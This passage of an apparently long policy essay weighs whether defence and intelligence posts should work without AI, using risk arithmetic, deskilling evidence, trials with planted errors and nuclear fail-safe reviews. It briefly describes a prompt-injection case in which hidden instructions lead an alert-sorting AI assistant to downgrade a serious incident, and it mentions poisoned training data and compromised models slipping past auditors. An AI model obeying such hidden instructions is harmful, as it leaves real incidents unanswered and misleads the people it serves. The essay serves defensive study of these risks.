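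Congress is encouraging wider use of AI. The House bill would create a framework for getting AI models onto the Pentagon's main platforms faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate version would require a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, which are software that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, as MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports. The House bill would also set up a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could help investigators find out whose work a compromised tool had affected if its records were detailed enough.

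The Pentagon's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, poses a different problem because staff are allowed to use it. An administrator can easily block one officer's account, but it is much harder to stop a colleague from asking the platform a question and passing the answer to that officer.

The institution also has to decide what counts as AI. A ban on chatbots would still allow AI-ranked search results. A ban on every program that relies on AI might remove the officer's spam filter. A short list of permitted programs would be easier to enforce, with everything else removed from the officer's computer. Technical staff would have to check the list after each software update, because a supplier can add an AI feature to a program that had none when the institution approved it.

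### What a locked room can prove

High-security institutions can already control what people bring into a room and what they do on its computers. These controls help establish the conditions under which someone worked, but none of them records how that person reached a judgment.

| Control | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on personal devices | Nobody brought in a phone, if guards search thoroughly | What the analyst asked a chatbot at home |
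| Room with no outside connection | Nobody inside could reach a public AI service | Whether the network inside the room has an AI tool of its own |
| Computer logs | Which programs and documents the analyst's account opened | What a colleague said, or who wrote a printed summary |

Keeping AI out of a role has the same limits as supervising an exam. Invigilators can say that a candidate had no notes during the exam, but not where the candidate got an idea. Similarly, an analyst could describe a problem to a chatbot the night before, leaving out the secret details, and arrive at work with a conclusion already in mind, and the written assessment might look exactly like one done without AI.

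An institution should therefore claim only what it can support. For example, it might say that an analyst worked in a room without AI from nine to five, opened sixty original documents and recorded a judgment before seeing anyone else's, but it could not say that AI had no influence on that judgment.

A colleague can gather further evidence by asking the analyst which documents mattered most, what nearly changed their mind and what they would expect to see if they were wrong. Someone who had taken their conclusion from an AI tool would probably find these questions harder than someone who had worked it out. But a well-prepared person could still pass, and an honest one might explain their reasoning badly, so the colleague shouldn't treat the answers as proof of whether the analyst used AI.

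How the institution treats people who admit using AI will affect what it learns. An analyst who expects to lose a security clearance for asking a chatbot for help has a strong reason to keep quiet. For minor breaches, it would be safer to let the person declare what happened and hand the case to someone else. The institution can reserve heavy penalties for concealing AI use and for putting secrets into a public service.

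### Losing the skill to work alone

An unassisted officer also has to be good at the work. The best-known recent evidence that AI may erode a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction.

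| Examinations without AI | Patients | Share in which doctors found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 22.4% |

The difference is 6 percentage points, which means doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall would be worrying if AI caused it. They may have become less attentive after getting used to a system that marked suspicious areas for them.

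The study cannot prove that, because it was observational and the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or a heavier workload may have left the doctors less time for each examination. The study also covered only a few months, so it doesn't show whether the decline would continue or how quickly practice would reverse it.

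The problem may be worse in a nuclear command. These doctors had regular practice, and their centres could calculate a detection rate. An early-warning officer may never see a real attack, so a loss of skill could go unnoticed for a whole career. Participants in the Federation's workshop also worried that people who depend too heavily on automation might panic if it failed. But armed forces already rehearse rare emergencies and could add exercises without AI.

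US senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton introduced the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* in the Senate on 4 June 2026. It would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills. Kelly argued that AI is making the military more capable but that "we can't lose the essential skills" it depends on (Sen. Kelly's office, *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*). A Senate committee included the proposal in its draft defence bill.

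The research it describes would answer some of the questions that the Polish study leaves open. Researchers would:

1. measure how well people do a task before they use AI for it;
2. follow their performance while they use AI;
3. take the AI away and measure again;
4. record how long people need to return to their earlier standard.

The bill would also have the Pentagon identify the jobs where lost skills are hardest to recover and judge whether current training prepares people for "degraded-mode operations". That term includes times when an AI system is compromised, as well as times when it is unavailable.

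The timetable is tight. The assessment would have to begin by 1 August 2027, and a first report would be due a year after the bill became law. If the bill passed into law at the start of January 2027 and the Pentagon started the assessment on the last permitted day, it would have about five months to produce preliminary findings. A report on the long-term studies would be due within three years of enactment. Finding people to measure before they use AI may be even harder, because so many staff already use GenAI.mil. Researchers might have to rely on new recruits, who have not yet learned the job, or on the few units that have held back from using it.

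The bill calls only for research and recommendations. It would not require anyone to practise without AI or reserve a post for people who do.

### What genuine separation would require

An institution that wanted an unassisted role would first have to keep AI out of the evidence that role relies on. An intelligence team would need a protected store of original intercepts and images, translators who do not use AI, and a complete list of what the agency has collected. The team would miss things that an AI search would find, because people cannot read everything. A warning centre would need the simple second display and separate connections to its sensors.

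People in the role would need regular practice on realistic cases, and the institution would have to record their results to notice any decline. It should not fill the post only with staff who have always worked with AI. It could rotate people through the role early in their careers, while they are learning the work, and bring them back for refresher periods. It would also need enough trained people to cover absences, or it will have to use substitutes who depend on AI.

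They would also need time to do the work by hand. Shanahan notes that leaders facing a nuclear decision may have days or weeks in some crises and only minutes in others. An unassisted team could examine the intelligence properly in the longer crises but do little more than compare displays in the shorter ones. The Federation's workshop noted that governments can create decision time without AI, for instance by changing doctrine. A government that decided not to launch on a warning alone would give its officers longer to discover that the warning was false.

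Finally, the rules have to apply to everyone whose work contributes to the judgment, including the director. A breach should have consequences for the decision as well as for the person. If someone in the role used AI on a case, their approval would not count, and another qualified person would have to start again from the original evidence. Most of this is feasible for a few posts with slow decisions, but even there the institution would be relying partly on people's word about what they did outside the room.

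## When an unassisted check lowers total risk, and how to test it

Keeping AI out of a role prevents some harm from compromised tools but adds some through slower or less accurate work. Nobody has published figures for either amount in a nuclear command or an intelligence agency. An institution can still set out the comparison, identify which figures determine the result, and measure several of them among its own staff.

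### The two sides of the calculation

An analyst can make a given kind of decision, such as whether a set of reports points to an invasion, with or without an AI tool. The decision can go wrong because a compromised tool corrupts it, because the analyst makes an honest mistake, or because the analyst is a malicious or coerced insider. All the values below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
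|---|---|---|
| c | Chance that a compromised tool acts on the decision | 1% |
| m_a | Chance that an assisted person misses the corruption | 80% |
| s | Share of cases in which the corruption still reaches an unassisted person | 50% |
| m_u | Chance that an unassisted person misses it when it does | 60% |
| e_a and e_u | Chance of an honest error with AI and without it | 2% and 3% |
| i_a and i_u | Chance of insider harm with AI and without it | Equal |
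| L_c, L_e and L_i | Loss from a corrupted decision, an honest error and insider harm | Varies |

The expected loss is then:

- with AI: L_c × c × m_a + L_e × e_a + L_i × i_a
- without AI: L_c × c × s × m_u + L_e × e_u + L_i × i_u

Adding the terms like this works if the events are rare enough that two of them seldom affect the same decision. Subtracting one line from the other shows that the restriction lowers total risk when

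L_c × c × (m_a − s × m_u) > L_e × (e_u − e_a) + L_i × (i_u − i_a)

The left side is the harm from compromise that the restriction prevents. The right side is the harm it adds.

Over 10,000 decisions, a compromised tool would act on 100. Assisted analysts would miss 80 of these. Only 50 would reach unassisted analysts, who would miss 30, so the restriction reduces corrupted decisions from 80 to 30. But it also raises honest errors from 200 to 300, so it does more harm than good if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

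The next table gives the same result in percentage points, counting the loss from one honest error as 1.

| Case | Harm prevented | Harm added | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses are equal | 0.5 | 1 | Does harm |
| A corrupted decision costs ten times as much as an honest error | 5 | 1 | Helps |
| The same, but all the corruption reaches the unassisted analyst, who misses it as often as an assisted one (s = 1, m_u = m_a) | 0 | 1 | Does harm |
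| Compromise and insider harm both cost ten times as much, and working without AI raises the chance of insider harm by 0.4 points | 5 | 5 | Breaks even |

In the third case, the analyst no longer uses the tool but still receives everything it corrupted. The restriction prevents none of the large loss, so it can't lower total risk at any loss ratio.

The result also depends on how often people follow the tool's wrong advice. In the experiments described earlier, the chance of following wrong advice ranged from about 8% for West Point cadets to about 80% for inexperienced radiologists. If assisted analysts resisted wrong advice as well as the cadets did, even an unassisted colleague who caught every corruption would save only 0.8 points at the tenfold loss, less than the 1 point lost to extra honest errors. Anything that helps assisted staff catch manipulation therefore weakens the case for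 taking the tool away.

### How often a tool would have to be compromised

The hardest value to estimate is c, because a well-hidden compromise leaves no record to count. An institution can instead calculate how large c would have to be for the restriction to break even. With the other values above and equal insider risk, the break-even value is 2% divided by the loss ratio, L_c / L_e. At a ratio of 10, the restriction helps if a compromised tool acts on more than 1 decision in 500. At a ratio of 100, the threshold is 1 in 5,000.

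Suppose a warning centre assesses 1,000 signals a year. If one decision in 500 were corrupted, there would be two corrupted assessments every year, which is a lot for an adversary who wants to stay hidden. If the centre instead expects one corrupted assessment every ten years, the corruption rate c is 1 in 10,000, and a corrupted assessment would have to do 200 times as much harm as an honest error to justify the restriction.

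Such a ratio is possible, but a nuclear command can't assume it just because the stakes are high, since an honest false alarm could also start a war. Corruption does more harm on average mainly because an adversary can choose when it happens, while most honest errors happen on ordinary days. The ratio would be much lower for a routine report that nobody would bother to sabotage.

The comparison so far assumes that one person decides alone. An institution could instead keep the assisted analyst, add an unassisted one, and hold a full review whenever they disagree. If their mistakes were independent, corruption would get past both of them in 24 of the 100 cases (0.8 × 0.3), and they would make the same honest error in at most about 6 of 10,000 decisions. This would require a second analyst and roughly 550 reviews, which would be feasible only for slow work. If the two analysts tend to fail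 on the same cases, corruption would get past both in more than 24.

### When two reviewers fail together

In engineering, a common-cause failure is a single event that disables several safeguards at once, such as a flood that stops both the main pump and its backup. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these failures as important contributors to risk in assessments of commercial nuclear power plants.

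According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the usual way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which is part of an international safety standard. The model divides each component's failures into a share that affects every copy at once and a remainder that affects each copy separately.

The same arithmetic works for people. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of corrupted reports. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same report 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a document that someone has removed from the database they both use. They then both miss 10% of corrupted reports because of the shared cause (0.5 × 0.2) and another 1% through separate mistakes (0.1 × 0.1). The total is 11%, nearly three times the rate when their misses are independent.

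A third reviewer who uses the same database would lower this only to 10.1%. Halving the shared cause, perhaps by giving one of the original two reviewers a separate copy of part of the evidence, would lower it to about 7%. An institution that can afford only one improvement should usually separate the evidence rather than hire another reviewer.

A backup doesn't have to be a person. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports a discussion of AI that might be used to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. Participants wanted diverse and redundant barriers, which could include checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. A physics model can have its own errors, but poisoning the AI system's training data would not affect it.

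Extra reviewers can make an institution less safe. Scott Sagan argued this about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons: the same error can affect the whole system, guards can leave the work to one another, and an organisation that feels safer can take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simple security system supported two of the three.

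The last of these reasons resembles Green's point about reassurance, and it has a large effect in the risk model. At the tenfold loss, one unassisted post produces a net benefit of 4 points. Suppose managers test their AI tools less because that post exists, and c rises from 1% to 1.1%. Every other post with similar stakes and an assisted officer then loses 0.8 points, so five such posts would cancel the whole benefit.

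### What airports learned from false bombs

An institution can measure how often its staff miss a corruption by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Airports have done this for years with a method called threat image projection, in which X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the machine reveals that the threat was false, and the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

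*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest published analysis of these tests. It covers about 1.2 million of them, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The machines added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items, without warning the screeners. Screeners who had done better on the false images were more likely to catch the real items, so scores on the false images did measure a useful skill.

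Scores on the false images also overstated the screeners' skill. Screeners found the hidden item in 79% of 1,184 covert tests, but their average score on the false images was higher and rose to about 90% over the four years. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on false images will probably not find 90% of real threats.

One reason is that the test images can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images in which the machine had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which the threat was in a bag. A screener could learn to score well by looking for signs of editing, without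 getting better at finding bombs.

Scores may also have risen because screeners saw the same threats repeatedly. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the tests became worse at separating good screeners from weaker ones. A basic comparison required 93 tests per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

An intelligence agency would face all these problems. If its planted errors were always wrong dates or misspelt names, analysts would become very good at finding those. The feedback might also falsely reassure them. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the machine added no image. An analyst who reports a strange summary and learns that nobody planted it could likewise conclude that it is harmless, when it may be the first real sign of a compromised tool.

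### A trial with planted errors

An agency could run the trial on closed cases, for which it now knows the right answer:

1. A small team outside the unit writes down what the imagined adversary can do, such as change the AI tool's summaries but not the original intercepts.
2. The team corrupts some of the cases. It adds a false statement to one summary, leaves a crucial report out of another and slants the wording of a third.
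3. It leaves most cases untouched.
4. It assigns the cases at random to analysts who have the AI tool and analysts who do not.
5. It records every wrong decision and the time each one took.

The corrupted cases give m_a and m_u, and the untouched ones give e_a and e_u. The untouched cases also help identify analysts who reject everything, who would catch every planted error but be useless at the job. Airports have trouble measuring false alarms. In Buser and colleagues' study, the machines could not distinguish them from stops for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid in a bag.

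To estimate s, the team would run an exercise in which it altered the AI system's output at an early step and tracked how often the change reached the unassisted analyst. A single estimate for the whole agency would be of little use, because the effects of a false summary may spread more or less widely than those of a missing document.

The team could judge success by a rule from Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*. A traditional penetration test checks whether an attacker can break into a computer. They propose testing whether an attacker with stated abilities can make the system fail at its purpose. In their example, an attacker hides instructions in a document that is later read by an AI assistant that sorts security alerts. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, so no human analyst sees it. The incident goes unanswered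 even though the attacker stole no password and changed no database. Because AI systems can respond differently to the same input, Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to report how often an attack works and under what conditions.

A nuclear command would have to run its trial on a simulator with no connection to the live warning network, because a planted attack warning that reached that network could cause the disaster the trial was meant to prevent.

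### How many catches are enough?

Suppose an officer misses 5% of planted errors. The chance of catching 58 in a row is 0.95 to the power of 58, or 5.1%, and the chance of catching 59 in a row is 4.8%. To claim a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, an institution therefore needs 59 catches without a miss. If the officer misses one, it needs 93 tests in total. Claiming a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence would take 299 straight catches.

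Slow work takes a long time to reach those numbers. An analyst who handles ten cases a week, with errors planted at the airport's rate of 2.9%, would see about 15 planted errors a year and need almost four years to reach 59. Twenty analysts together could reach 59 in about ten weeks, but the result would be a group average, which could hide one analyst who misses far more than the rest.

The agency needs fewer tests if it only wants to know whether unassisted analysts miss fewer errors than assisted ones. If the true miss rates were 60% and 80%, about 80 planted errors for each group would give it a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

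The confidence applies only to errors like those in the test. If all 59 were false statements, the agency has learned nothing about missing reports. Suppose analysts catch every false statement, and so get a perfect score, but never notice a missing report. An adversary who inserted false statements half the time and removed reports the other half would succeed in half of all attempts. One who knew how the agency ran its tests would remove reports every time. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would still not cover missing reports.

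The agency can test a wider range of attacks by asking several outside teams to invent them independently and by keeping some methods back for surprise tests. It should also keep the designs away from the AI systems it is worried about. But no sample can represent a method that nobody has thought of, which is a reason to separate the evidence as well as test the people. Slow influence over months is especially hard to include, because the agency would have to slant an analyst's tool for a year and might damage the analyst's judgment.

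### Fail-safe reviews of nuclear systems

Tests of officers cannot show whether two displays use the same database or whether an order can bypass the people meant to approve it. Nuclear states can look for such faults in a fail-safe review, a broad inspection of the safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The term goes back at least to the 1950s. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes a 1958 US Air Force memorandum on bombers that would take off on warning but continue to their targets only if they received a specific instruction, so no bomb would fall if communications failed. Modern examples include the two-person rule and coded locks that someone must release before a weapon can work.

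The United States is the only nuclear-armed country known to have made comprehensive reviews of this kind. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, chaired the independent committee that carried out the first one between 1990 and 1992. It had to assess both the protection against unauthorised use and whether an authorised order would be carried out reliably and in time. A review of an AI restriction could usefully cover the same two questions, because a rule can make one kind of failure rarer and the other more common. Berghofer links the review to one known change, the coded control devices that the Navy added to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s.

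Congress ordered a second review in its defence act for fiscal 2022. The review was to cover the weapons, the command network and the warning systems, including the danger of a false warning, according to *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that had campaigned for it. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress has received a briefing, although Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that no briefing had taken place. The findings are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the reviewers examined AI, and the systems may have changed since.

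Britain and France prefer different arrangements. NTI (2025) summarised a meeting at which British officials opposed an American-style independent review. They said that Britain continuously reviews its own safeguards and that the United States also reviews those safeguards independently every year. Berghofer says France keeps the chain responsible for security separate from the chain that would carry out an order, and reports to its parliament on these controls.

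In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams lists three assumptions that used to be safer and that reviewers now have to question: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that governments can test the technology adequately. She wants a new generation of reviews that take AI into account.

Such a review could start from one decision and trace each piece of evidence back to its sensor or original document, marking every point where an AI system selects, combines or rewrites it. Any point on the route to both officers is a possible common cause of failure. The reviewers could then cut off the AI systems during an exercise and see whether the officers still receive enough information to decide in time. A review with access to the whole network could also find shared suppliers and connections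 that no single unit knows about. Its findings would apply only to the system as it was on the day of the inspection, and a later software update could invalidate them.

### Results that would change each side's conclusion

Much of the disagreement over restrictions is about quantities that trials and reviews could estimate.

| Position | What to measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
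| Some posts should be free of AI | s, and how many planted errors unassisted staff miss | Most of the corruption reaches them, and they miss it about as often as assisted staff do |
| Human checks give false reassurance | How many planted errors reviewers catch, and how much effort goes into testing AI tools before and after the check begins | Reviewers catch most errors, including missing evidence, and the testing continues as before |
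| Restrictions cost too much capability | Honest errors and time with and without AI, on realistic cases | The gap is small, or there is time to add an unassisted judgment without removing the tool |
| Checking the tools is enough | How many deliberately compromised models auditors find, and how many sound ones they reject | Auditors often miss the compromised models |

Insider risk is harder to test because an agency cannot count betrayals it never discovered. But it can calculate how much additional insider risk would cancel the benefit (0.4 percentage points in the example above) and ask its security staff whether removing the tool and its records could plausibly add that much.

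Two people could accept every measurement and still disagree about how often adversaries compromise AI tools. At a loss ratio of 100, with the other illustrative values unchanged, a person should favour the restriction if they think a compromised tool acts on 1 decision in 1,000, but oppose it if they think the rate is 1 in 100,000. The agency cannot estimate this rate from planted errors, because it chooses how many to plant.
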